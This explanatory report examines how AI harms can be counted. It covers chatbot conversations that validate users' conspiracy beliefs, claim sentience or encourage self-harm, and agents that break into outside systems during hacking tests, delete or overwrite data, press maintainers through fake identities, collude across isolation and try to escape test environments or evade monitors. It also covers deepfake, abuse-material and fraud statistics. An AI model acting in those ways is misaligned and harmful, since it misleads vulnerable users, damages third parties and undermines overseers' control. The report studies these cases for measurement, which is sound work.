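| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

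In the sample of 1.5 million conversations, about 1,140 (0.076%) had severe potential for reality distortion and about 720 (0.048%) showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief. The researchers looked for these signs in 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential, so the 720 cannot be treated as a share of the 1,140 severe cases. If the 7,200 were all the moderate and severe cases in the sample, about one in ten showed such signs.

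The severe conversations often followed the same pattern. A user suspected that relatives, colleagues or the government were watching them, and asked Claude whether they were crazy. Claude treated glitches and coincidences as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and the user returned with a larger conspiracy theory. Claude seldom invented the false claim itself, and more often endorsed what the user already believed or gave precise answers to questions nobody could answer, such as what another person was thinking.

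Users who delegated their actions to the AI typically asked for a complete script. Some wanted every message to a romantic partner written for them, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending it. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent AI-written messages to partners, relatives or former partners, and many quickly regretted it. In another group of about 50, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, and some had ended relationships or lost money. Most still believed the theories.

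In the terms used for the Replit deletion, "potential" mainly covers harmful outputs and how users respond to them, while "actualized" means there is evidence of a harmful event. Neither label measures lasting injury. A classifier also can't verify what happened outside the chat. If a user calls their partner abusive and Claude agrees, the transcript alone doesn't establish whether Claude distorted the situation or assessed it correctly.

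Sharma and colleagues think the actualized figures are probably lower bounds, because they could detect a harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone who sends a message and regrets it the next day may never tell Claude. Finding no actualized value judgement distortion is also weak evidence that none occurred, since people can adopt someone else's values without noticing and so never mention it.

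False positives, by contrast, inflate the measured rate. If the classifiers wrongly found actualized reality distortion in one conversation in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about the same as the published rate. The published 95% interval, 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts only for sampling error. The researchers advise against treating the rates as precise estimates. The order of magnitude seems more trustworthy than the second digit, but only if the classifiers produce very few false positives.

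### Which conversations carry the risk

The rates vary widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The figure was about 5% for society and culture, about 5% for health and wellness, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. A chatbot that behaved exactly like Claude but had fewer programmers among its users would therefore have a higher overall rate.

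The researchers also rated four *amplifying factors*, which aren't harms in themselves:

- *authority projection*, when the user treats the chatbot as a superior;
- *attachment*, such as regarding it as a romantic partner;
- *reliance*, when the user struggles to function without it;
- *vulnerability*, such as being in a mental health crisis.

Severe vulnerability was the most common, at about one conversation in 300. Like OpenAI's figures, this reflects how often users are in trouble, not how often the chatbot harmed them. The rate can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.15% to judge whether Claude's users are worse off, because OpenAI's figure is a share of people rather than conversations, and severe vulnerability covers much more than suicidal planning.

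As each factor became more severe, both potential and actualized disempowerment generally became more common. Authority projection and attachment were most strongly associated with potential harm becoming actual. Some of this may be because the definitions overlap. A user who writes "tell me what to do" is both deferring to an authority and handing over an action, and one model rated both from the same transcript. But that overlap doesn't obviously explain the result for vulnerability, whose criteria concern the user's circumstances.

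### The rising trend and the approving users

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues instead studied the trend in more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, increasing sharply around June. Actualized cases also became more common in the summer but declined towards the end of the period.

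The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, which suggests that the new models weren't the only cause. Personal subjects became more common in the sample, but this explains only part of the increase, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

The mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Suppose 1,000 people each rate a conversation one month and 20 of those conversations are worrying, a rate of 2%. If the model then gets better at programming, and 250 people who would have complained about broken code no longer leave a rating, the same 20 conversations become 2.7% of the remaining 750. The study can't separate these explanations, so the trend is poor evidence that Claude became more harmful per conversation.

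Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion. They also did so more often than average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. They approved much less often than average when there were signs that their actions or value judgements had been distorted, probably because regret is one of the signs used by the classifier.

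A company that relied on complaints or satisfaction scores could therefore miss reality distortion altogether, because the people affected are pleased. Training on such ratings might also encourage it. To investigate this, the researchers tested a *preference model*, a program that scores replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies didn't much change the share that were disempowering, so the scores neither reflected users' apparent preference for such replies nor counteracted it.

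### Nineteen people who reported harm

A random sample contains few severe cases, and Sharma and colleagues could examine each conversation only in isolation. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) instead collected the chat histories of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, in some cases through relatives. Many came from a support group, and journalists referred others. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but some very long ones raised the mean to 82.

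The researchers read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts" and "the chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient". A language model then applied the codes to every message. On a test set of 560 messages, its overall agreement with the human majority was 0.57 (kappa), compared with 0.61 among the humans. The model applied some codes very poorly, with a kappa of 0.08 for messages in which the chatbot misrepresents its abilities.

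For the two most sensitive codes, people read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent ones. The automated count of violent messages was therefore more than 60% too high, even in logs where such messages were unusually likely. In a random sample of users, where true cases are rarer, a much larger share of flags would probably be false.

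The logs show how a delusion can develop over weeks or months. The chatbot flattered the user in more than 70% of its messages, attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5%, and claimed or implied sentience in 21.2%. Of the users' messages, 15.5% showed delusional thinking. Some participants used special messages to carry "their" chatbot's personality into new conversations, which would be hard to recognise when reading one conversation at a time. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

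The chatbot responded inconsistently to crises. After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, it discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts, 17% and 33%. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, so these rates may not apply to current models.

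Moore and colleagues also studied which kinds of messages were associated with longer conversations. For each message, they predicted how many more would follow, controlling for how far through the conversation it came. Romantic messages from either the user or the chatbot were associated with more than twice as many remaining messages, and a chatbot's claim to be sentient was associated with over 50% more.

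This result is close to a finding that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. Among messages at the same relative position, those with more messages after them come from longer conversations. At the halfway point, for example, 200 remaining messages means 400 in total. Romantic messages may prolong the conversation, or people who are already absorbed may both talk longer and fall in love, so the result doesn't show that romance kept people talking. The order of messages is slightly more informative. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

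### Why these cases can't give a rate

None of the percentages from the 19 logs applies to chatbot users in general. The researchers selected people because they had been harmed and left out logs without signs of delusion, so every log was bound to show delusions. Nobody knows how many users the 19 came from, or how many others suffered similar harm without finding the support group or speaking to a journalist.

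The logs can't show how dangerous a particular behaviour is, either. In all but one of them, the chatbot claimed or implied sentience. To see how little that reveals about risk, suppose that a chatbot has a million users, that 100 of them develop delusions, and that all 100 have seen such claims:

| Share of unharmed users who have seen the claims | Unharmed users who have seen them | Risk of delusions among everyone who has |
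|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 200,000 | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 9% |

The logs of the 100 harmed users would look identical whether claims of sentience are a common quirk that hardly ever precedes delusions or a serious warning sign. To tell which is true, researchers would have to code the logs of similar users who were not harmed in the same way. The companies already hold those logs.

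## Records of unauthorized actions by AI agents

A conversation is a reasonable unit for counting what chatbots do, but it works badly for AI agents because one instruction can set off hundreds of actions on many computers, including computers owned by people who have never heard of the agent. Agent logs record these actions directly, so they can show a deletion or a break-in that a chat transcript would at best mention. But published counts of agent incidents use different units, and the totals for one event can differ by a factor of hundreds.

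### The same run in different units

A *run* is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction until the agent stops. A *tool call* is one use of a tool, such as running a command or opening a web page. An action is *unauthorized* if it goes beyond what the person or organization in charge of the agent has permitted.

Suppose a web-hosting company asks an agent to free up space on a test server. The agent makes 200 tool calls, and in ten of them it tries to delete files on the company's live servers. Four of these attempts fail. The other six delete files from three servers that host two customers' websites. One customer restores everything from a backup, and the other loses a year of orders.

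| What the analyst counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Runs with an unauthorized action | 1 |
| Unauthorized tool calls, including failed ones | 10 |
| Unauthorized tool calls that succeeded | 6 |
| Affected servers | 3 |
| Customers whose files disappeared | 2 |
| Customers with a lasting loss | 1 |

If the company made 1,000 such runs that month and the other 999 went well, 0.1% of runs went wrong, but only 0.005% of tool calls did. Retries can also inflate the number of tool calls, since an agent may retry a failed command 50 times without doing any damage. The last two rows matter most for measuring harm.

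Real logs also show a higher failure rate per session than per call. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) examines a workshop where people who maintain biological databases used a coding agent. The agent made 5,816 tool calls in 153 sessions, and 75 sessions (49%) contained some kind of failure. If each of those had only one faulty call, the failure rate per call would be 1.3%.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published unusually clear counts of one event. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, which occurred in 10 of the runs. AISI warns that these were not 19 separate incidents, because most were part of one agent's sustained effort. The AI Incident Database records the whole event as one incident. The most serious action was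 an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project, which a volunteer maintainer refused, and AISI (2026) stated in October that the event caused no real-world harm. The number of harms may therefore be zero, although that count leaves out the trouble the agent caused the maintainer by using fake identities to press for the code's acceptance.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Some agents found and used material that earlier ones had left behind, so the nine runs provide less evidence of a difference between the models than nine unrelated runs would.

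### Tens of thousands of incidents

The largest published figure comes from unnamed sources. In *Scoop*, published by the news site Axios on September 26, 2026, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. These were cases in which a model "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic", such as hijacking a website or trying to avoid monitoring. The total included successful and unsuccessful attempts, from both testing and real use. In some of the tests, the companies were deliberately trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm, but the investigations were still going on, so some may have caused harm that had not yet been found.

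Testing alone could produce a total of this size. Mills cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its closed test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment, where the task couldn't be solved from inside. A million runs like that would yield 15,000 incidents, and Mills's sources say that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. The total depends heavily on how much the companies test and how hard they provoke the models. Researchers can't use it to estimate harm unless someone separates tests from real use, and attempts from actions that caused damage.

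The figure should not be dismissed either. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models at the time, and some of the episodes it had recently disclosed did affect outsiders. In one, its agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

### The investigated break-ins

A few events are much better documented. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks. The three spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its own records and described three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September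 it added a fourth and assessed the models' conduct.

| Event | Setting | Agents or runs | What was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, July 2026 | Testing | About 700 agents | Hugging Face's production servers |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Testing | 4 runs | One company's credentials and user data, with some records deleted |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Testing | 1 run | 15 systems that ran a malicious package, and a security company's database |
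| Anthropic research model | Testing | 1 run | One company's application |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Testing | 1 run | Outside systems |

At OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. This is listed as one incident in the AI Incident Database, and the direct victim was one company. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' behavior, so their report is much better evidence of what the agents did than of what Hugging Face or its users lost.

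The 700 agents' decisions to join the attack were linked, so the investigation documents one very large event rather than 700 independent signs of danger. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were a few percent at most. But of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase, over 90% quickly took part. They believed that helping the group's research on cheating would be broadly useful, and they tended to help their peers. Repeating the tests might produce no attack at all, or another one with hundreds of participants.

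Anthropic's two reports show that ranking incidents by damage can differ from ranking them by conduct. In July the company called the Opus 4.7 case the most serious in its impact. In September it was most worried by Mythos 5, which went to great lengths to publish its package despite considerable evidence that the systems it could reach were real. METR's list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, also grades conduct, using tiers based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. On such a scale, an elaborate deception that hurt nobody can rank above the loss of a company's database. This makes sense for anticipating worse behaviour, but adding up the grades would not measure total harm.

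The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions. A system that relied on victims' complaints would have missed both cases, and a news database would have missed them until Anthropic made them public.

All five events happened in tests of hacking ability, and Anthropic's models ran without the safeguards that protect its released products. The company thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. The break-ins count as AI incidents under the OECD's definition, which includes harm from the development of AI systems, but they provide little evidence about the risk to a customer who asks an agent to do an everyday task such as organizing files.

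### Accidental damage in ordinary use

AISI's 19 actions don't help estimate that risk either, because they also come from a test. AISI also funds the Loss of Control Observatory, which collects users' posts on X. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that the Observatory logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice June's number. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, and the publicity may have led more people to post about their own agents. Each post is also only an allegation, and people can lose control of an agent without it causing any damage.

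Wang and colleagues provide the best available breakdown of actual damage. Of the 199 agent incidents in their catalogue, 72 caused real-world harm, and 62 of those involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases, including the Replit deletion. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* similarly concludes that coding agents' most consequential failures come from ordinary tasks, not deliberate misuse.

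*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 207 incidents and exploits and found that 44% involved writing to files, for example replacing real content with generated data, while 39% involved deletion and 17% involved leaking secrets such as passwords. A case definition limited to deleted files would miss the largest group. Overwriting may also be harder to notice than deletion, since the file is still there.

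These catalogues surely miss many cases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compared incidents with "agent" in the title in two press-based collections, 20 from AIAAIC and 16 from the AI Incident Database, and found only six in both. An estimate based on this overlap would put the total at about 53 (20 × 16 / 6), counting only publicized incidents. Security companies also publish tallies, but they sell protection against the incidents they count, so their lists are most useful as leads to check against original sources.

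Session logs record incidents whether or not they were publicized. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 real coding sessions and looks for episodes in which the agent's work departed from what the developer wanted. In 10.2% of these episodes (not of all sessions), the agent did more than the developer had asked, for instance by changing code in response to a question. The developer can probably undo much of this overreach with a click.

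### How a count can rise while behaviour stays the same

Anthropic's count of incidents rose from three to four because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a batch. The fourth incident was the earliest, from January. A chart by date of disclosure would show no incidents in the first half of 2026 and four afterwards, which could easily be mistaken for a sudden deterioration. The count of agents in the Hugging Face attack rose even more. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that the investigation raised it from one or two to about 700, although the agents had done nothing new in the meantime.

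A hypothetical example illustrates how such changes combine. Each month, 100 of a company's agent runs include a successful unauthorized action, and another 400 include only failed attempts.

| Month | Change in counting | Incidents announced |
|---|---|---|
| January | Counts successes only; the monitor catches 20% | 20 |
| February | A better monitor catches 80% | 80 |
| March | The definition now includes failed attempts | 400 |
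| April | The company also searches the January and February logs again | 1,100 |

April's figure of 1,100 consists of 400 new cases and 700 from January and February. The new search finds 800 of the 1,000 cases from those two months, and the company had already announced 100 of those 800. April's figure is 55 times January's, though the agents behaved the same way throughout.

To find the real trend, the company would have to keep its logs, apply one definition and one monitor to every month of them, and sort the cases by when they happened. It would also have to treat improvements in the monitor as a break in the series, as statisticians do when a census changes its questions.

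### The denominators that companies would have to publish

Anthropic later widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This wider search found no further case as severe as the four. The July search found six offending runs among 141,006, or 4.3 per 100,000. The wider search found seven in 481 million transcripts, or about 1.5 per 100 million, a rate almost 3,000 times lower.

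The first rate is closer to a measure of danger, because it covers only hacking tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. Most of the 481 million transcripts presumably offered little opportunity for a break-in, and some are logs of subagents, so one run can contribute several transcripts. A company could lower its rate per transcript, and so make its agents look safer, by searching more harmless records.

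Exposure also depends on how long an agent works. The seven runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and a ten-minute run offers far fewer opportunities for harm. Companies would therefore need to publish hours of work as well as the number of runs, much as robotaxi operators would need to publish miles as well as trips.

The task also matters. At OpenAI, many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) found that in six of 22 incidents, the agent was documented as unable to complete its task within its permitted limits. For nine others, the reports don't make clear whether it could. Impossible tasks may well be a major cause of unauthorized actions, but we can't tell from six cases how risky they are without knowing how many impossible tasks agents simply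 gave up on.

The right denominator therefore depends on the question:

| Question | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a customer's task end in damage? | Customers' runs that lost or exposed data | Customers' runs in which the agent could change or share data |
| How many customers suffer a loss? | Customers with a loss in the period | Customers who used agents in the period |
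| How often do agents exceed their limits when a task is impossible? | Runs with an unauthorized action | Runs whose task has no permitted solution |
| How dangerous is testing to outsiders? | Outside organizations harmed | Test runs that could reach outside systems |

More than 120 organizations have proposed a shared system under which participants would disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records of them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Incident reports alone won't show how frequent such mishaps are, because calculating a rate also requires data on how much the agents were used.

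Companies would also have to estimate how many cases their searches miss, for example by planting known cases in the logs. If a search finds 60 of 100 planted cases and 30 real ones, the true number is probably about 50, provided that the real cases are no harder to spot than the planted ones. The worst cases can be harder to spot. In a test of a new kind of monitor that reads a model's reasoning, Anthropic found that it would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5.

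## Surveys, complaints and health records

A company's logs record only what happens on its own systems, so they can miss victims who never used its product. A girl whose classmate used an app to make a fake nude photograph of her may never have opened the app, and a grandfather who sent money to a scammer with a cloned voice used only a telephone. Researchers can find such people by surveying a random sample of the population. Because they know how many people they questioned, the share who report a harm gives its prevalence directly, and they don't have to guess at exposure from web traffic or business spending.

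Surveys also reach people who never complained. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) found that 30.9% of adults whose intimate images had been abused had told nobody. Thorn, an American nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, found in 2025 that one in five minors who had faced an online sexual interaction kept it to themselves. Only 46% of these minors sought support offline, so a count from police or schools would miss more than half of them.

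But people forget, misdate and misunderstand, and they can't report a harm they don't know about. These errors matter most when few people are harmed, as with sexual deepfakes.

### Sexual deepfakes of adults

Umbach and her co-authors surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023, with samples that matched each country by age, gender and region. They asked about *image-based sexual abuse*, which means taking, creating or sharing intimate images of a person without consent, or threatening to share them. They found that 22.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of these.

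Deepfakes are a small part of this. Umbach and colleagues cite an earlier study of theirs, in which 1.2% of respondents reported that somebody had made a sexual or nude deepfake of them that they had not agreed to. In a sample of 16,693, that is about 200 people, or 20 per country, which is too few to compare countries. A few wrong answers could also inflate the figure. If 0.5% of people were victims and 0.7% of everyone else said yes by mistake or as a joke, the survey would show about 1.2%, and more than half of those who said yes would not be victims. The survey could just as plausibly miss victims, since a woman whose picture circulates in a closed forum may never learn of it.

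Men reported more deepfakes than women did. Men and women reported image-based abuse as a whole at the same rate, but women described greater harm, so prevalence alone would not show the difference in severity.

Wording and sampling can matter more than any of this. Earlier estimates for the sharing of intimate images without consent range from 1.1% to 28.5%. Some come from surveys of university students, and some cover only images posted online while others include those sent by text or email.

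### Sexual deepfakes of children

UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) gives the broadest estimate for children. UNICEF, Interpol and ECPAT, a network against child sexual exploitation, surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries. In some countries, 1 in 25 said that someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. UNICEF estimates the total across the 11 countries at 1.2 million children or more.

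UNICEF says 1.2 million children "disclosed" this, but only about 11,000 children took part. Even if every country had matched the highest rate, about 440 of them would have said yes. UNICEF estimated the 1.2 million by applying each country's rate to its population of young internet users. In a country with 20 million of them, each yes among 1,000 children represents 20,000, so ten children who answered yes because they misread the question would add 200,000 victims to the estimate.

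Chance adds further uncertainty. In a simple random sample of 1,000 children, a rate of 4% means 40 children, with a 95% interval of about 2.8% to 5.2%. A rate of 1% means ten children, with an interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. People also tend to date memorable events too recently. If children count anything from the last 15 months as "the past year", a harm that occurs at a steady rate will look 25% more common than it is.

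Some of the children may not have known what the question was about. UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) covers ten countries from the same project, including Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan. Where few children used AI, a substantial number didn't know what it was. When asked about their worries over AI, an average of 23% said they didn't know or preferred not to answer. The fieldwork ended in early 2025, so the estimate also predates the sexualised images of real people that users made with the chatbot Grok the following winter. UNICEF's statement doesn't give separate rates for girls and boys.

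*AI and non-AI facilitated online child sexual victimisation* (Cubitt et al., 2026) surveyed Australian adolescents nationally. According to a summary from the member of parliament Kate Chaney (2026), at least one in 25 Australians had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI before turning 18, or had a close friend who had.

| Survey | Whose experience counts | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
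| Umbach's earlier study | The adult respondent | Not limited to one year | 1.2% |
| UNICEF, 11 countries | The child respondent | Past year | Up to 4% |
| Cubitt et al., Australia | The respondent or a close friend | Before age 18 | At least 4% |

Including friends in the question greatly raises the rate. If each respondent would hear if any of four close friends had been a victim, a yes could refer to any of five people, and a personal rate of about 0.8% would be enough to produce 4%. This calculation is only approximate, because friends often know the same victim and many victims tell nobody.

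Chaney's summary also says that AI was involved in 26% of cases in which someone shared sexual images without consent, and that girls had higher overall rates of online victimisation. Without AI, some of these offenders would have used a real photograph instead, so the number of cases would have fallen by less than 26%.

### Counting AI-made abuse material

Two organisations count child sexual abuse material directly. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British nonprofit whose analysts examine suspected material and get it taken offline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the American clearinghouse to which internet companies must report any suspected material they become aware of.

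IWF (2026) found 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, an increase of 26,385%. But Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) reports that the British foundation's total for AI images and videos rose by 14%, to just over 8,000. If both figures cover the same material, still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600.

Offenders may have moved to video as the generators improved. Analysts may also have recognised fewer of the still images, because one sign they look for is obvious mistakes, and better generators make fewer of them. This count could therefore fall while the amount of material grows.

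Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI images that the foundation assessed. This doesn't necessarily contradict the higher rate among men in Umbach's study, because the two sources cover different ages and count different things. A survey counts each victim once, including those whose images stayed on a classmate's phone, while an image count gives more weight to victims whose pictures offenders produce in large numbers and post where analysts find them.

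The American figures are far larger. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 AI-related reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. Few of these are comparable with the British total:

| What the figure counts | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Images and videos that IWF analysts identified as AI-generated | Over 8,000 | 2025 |
| Reports to NCMEC with any link to generative AI | 1.5 million | 2025 |
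| The same, without Amazon's AI division | About 400,000 | 2025 |
| Reports of people possessing, making or trying to make AI abuse material | 182,000 | 2025 |
| Images and videos that NCMEC staff classed as AI-generated | 158,000 | 2023–2025 |
| Identified victims of AI-generated material | More than 275 | 2023–2025 |

A count of files is a poor measure of the number of victims. In NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, which covers all child sexual abuse material and not just AI-generated material, only 48% of the images that companies submitted were unique. Pictures of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions.

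### One company's effect on the American count

Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, traces most of the 2025 rise to the "Generative AI" checkbox on NCMEC's reporting form, which companies tick for different reasons. Amazon scanned its AI training data by comparing each file's *hash*, a short digital fingerprint, with a database of known abuse images of real children. It reported each match with the box ticked.

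In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the box ticked, and 380,000 of them came from Amazon. Amazon said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Many probably didn't concern abuse material at all, since the company had deliberately set a loose threshold for matches and acknowledged a high percentage of false positives. In the meantime, the New York Times had presented the total as a flood of AI-made images, and a press release for a Senate bill had cited the article.

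Amazon's AI division sent 30,759 reports of all kinds in 2024 and 1.1 million AI-related ones in 2025. Even if every report from 2024 had been AI-related, the division would still account for about three quarters of the national increase. NCMEC says these reports contained no information that police could act on. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), Fallon McNulty, who runs the reporting service, called the volume an outlier and said Amazon had disclosed almost nothing about where the material came from.

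The remaining 400,000 or so reports are still about six times the 2024 total, but they don't show a sixfold rise in AI-made material either. About 133,000 lack information on how AI was involved, and another 12,000 concern training data. Of the 182,000 reports about offenders, 145,000 involve users who gave an AI tool an existing abuse file without a text prompt, 30,000 involve attempts to generate material from an uploaded file and a prompt, and only about 7,000 involve users who generated or possessed AI-made material.

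Companies also overlook such material. Between 2023 and 2025 they labelled just over 11,000 files as AI-generated, while NCMEC staff labelled 158,000. The companies' labels therefore greatly understate one part of the problem, even though the 1.5 million figure exaggerates another. Comparing 2026 with 2025 will also be difficult, because Amazon had changed how it reports by early 2026.

Complaints from children are less prone to this kind of distortion because a company cannot file 380,000 of them. Report Remove, a British service, lets under-18s ask for the removal of sexual images of themselves. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) records 420 reports of images that children believed to be fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The rate of reports has roughly doubled, though greater awareness of the service could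 explain part of the increase.

The 397 reports surely understate the number of victims by a wide margin. Britain has roughly five million people aged 12 to 17. If just 1% of them were victims in a year, only about 0.8% of victims would have reported it. A children's charity official quoted in IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* says the children who call the charity's helpline are often frightened, ashamed and unsure where to turn.

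### Fraud that may or may not involve AI

Fraud surveys find many victims, but their data can rarely be used to identify which of them were deceived with the help of AI. For Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), the research organisation NORC interviewed 4,682 American adults in March and April 2026. About 91% had encountered a cyberattack or an attempted scam, which included spam from a stranger. 17% had lost money, and 7% had got it back. The median loss was $235.

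About a third of respondents had encountered a scammer who pretended to be someone they knew, for example in a text or a voicemail. Some of these scams may have used cloned voices, but the answers don't separate them from text messages. The question also asked whether people had *ever* encountered such a scam, so the figure includes cases from before voice cloning was easy.

Asking people directly about AI would make some of their answers unreliable. A good voice clone sounds like the real person, so victims may not know that AI was involved. Other respondents may read the words "AI scam" and start to suspect any caller who sounded odd. Mengesha and colleagues suggest combining census data with survey rates to estimate how many people encounter voice-clone fraud. Interviewers would then need to ask something people can answer, such as whether a caller sounded like a relative who later denied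 having called.

Surveys can also help to interpret complaints by showing how often victims report scams. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) likewise found that 17% had lost money to a scam. Only 28% of them had reported it to local or state authorities, and 15% to federal law enforcement. Both polls used the same NORC panel, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had used separate panels.

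About 4,400 of the investment-fraud complaints the FBI received in 2025, or roughly 6%, mentioned AI. If those were 15% of the true number, there would have been about 29,000 cases. That estimate could be too high, because people who lose their savings probably report it more often than people who lose $235. It could also be too low, because victims who never realised that the adviser on a video call was fake would not have mentioned AI.

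### Cyber incidents and software flaws

A change in survey results over time is easier to interpret than a single result, if the questions stay the same. The research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026. In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman reports no detectable increase since the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

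This offers more reassurance if such polls can detect small increases. For example, a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) project used an ordinary national sample of 1,320 respondents. Its *design effect*, which measures the precision lost by weighting the answers to match the population, was 1.67. The survey was therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people (1,320 / 1.67).

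Suppose that two polls of this quality measure a harm that affected 10% of adults in the first. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise at the usual 5% significance level, the rise has to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. If the second rate is 14.6%, that gives:

*2.8 × √[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.146 × 0.854) / 790] ≈ 0.046*

The polls could thus easily miss anything smaller than a rise from 10% to 14.6%, or about 12 million more American adults. If a harm affected 2% at first, the rate would have to more than double, to about 4.5%, for the polls to detect the change reliably. Each poll would need around 25,000 interviews to reliably detect a rise from 10% to 11%.

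If polls of ordinary size show no change, a sudden wave of attacks on individuals is therefore unlikely, but a substantial increase is still possible. These polls also miss data thefts that people haven't noticed and losses at companies. Attacks that used AI could even have risen while other attacks fell, leaving the total flat.

Recorded software flaws, by contrast, more than doubled. The French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that the year's total had passed 100,000 and the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. A flaw is only a hazard until someone exploits it, and VulnCheck found that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws. Finding more flaws can make people safer if developers fix them before attackers can use them.

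But because the total doubled while the share stayed at 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws also doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. This doesn't contradict the polls, because the number of flaws can double without a similar change in the number of victims. One exploited flaw may expose a single company and another may expose millions of people.

### The Danish psychiatric notes

Health records can contain clinicians' descriptions of injuries that the patients they examined would never mention in a survey. Olsen, Østergaard and colleagues searched the psychiatric records of a Danish region with 1.4 million residents for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings. PsyPost reports that the records covered nearly 54,000 patients and more than ten million notes, from September 2022 to June 2025.

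The search found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots, according to Futurism. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that the researchers read these notes and identified 38 patients for whom chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences. Most often, delusions had grown worse or more fixed. These patients were identified through routine care, whereas the 19 people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied were included only after they had found a support group or a journalist.

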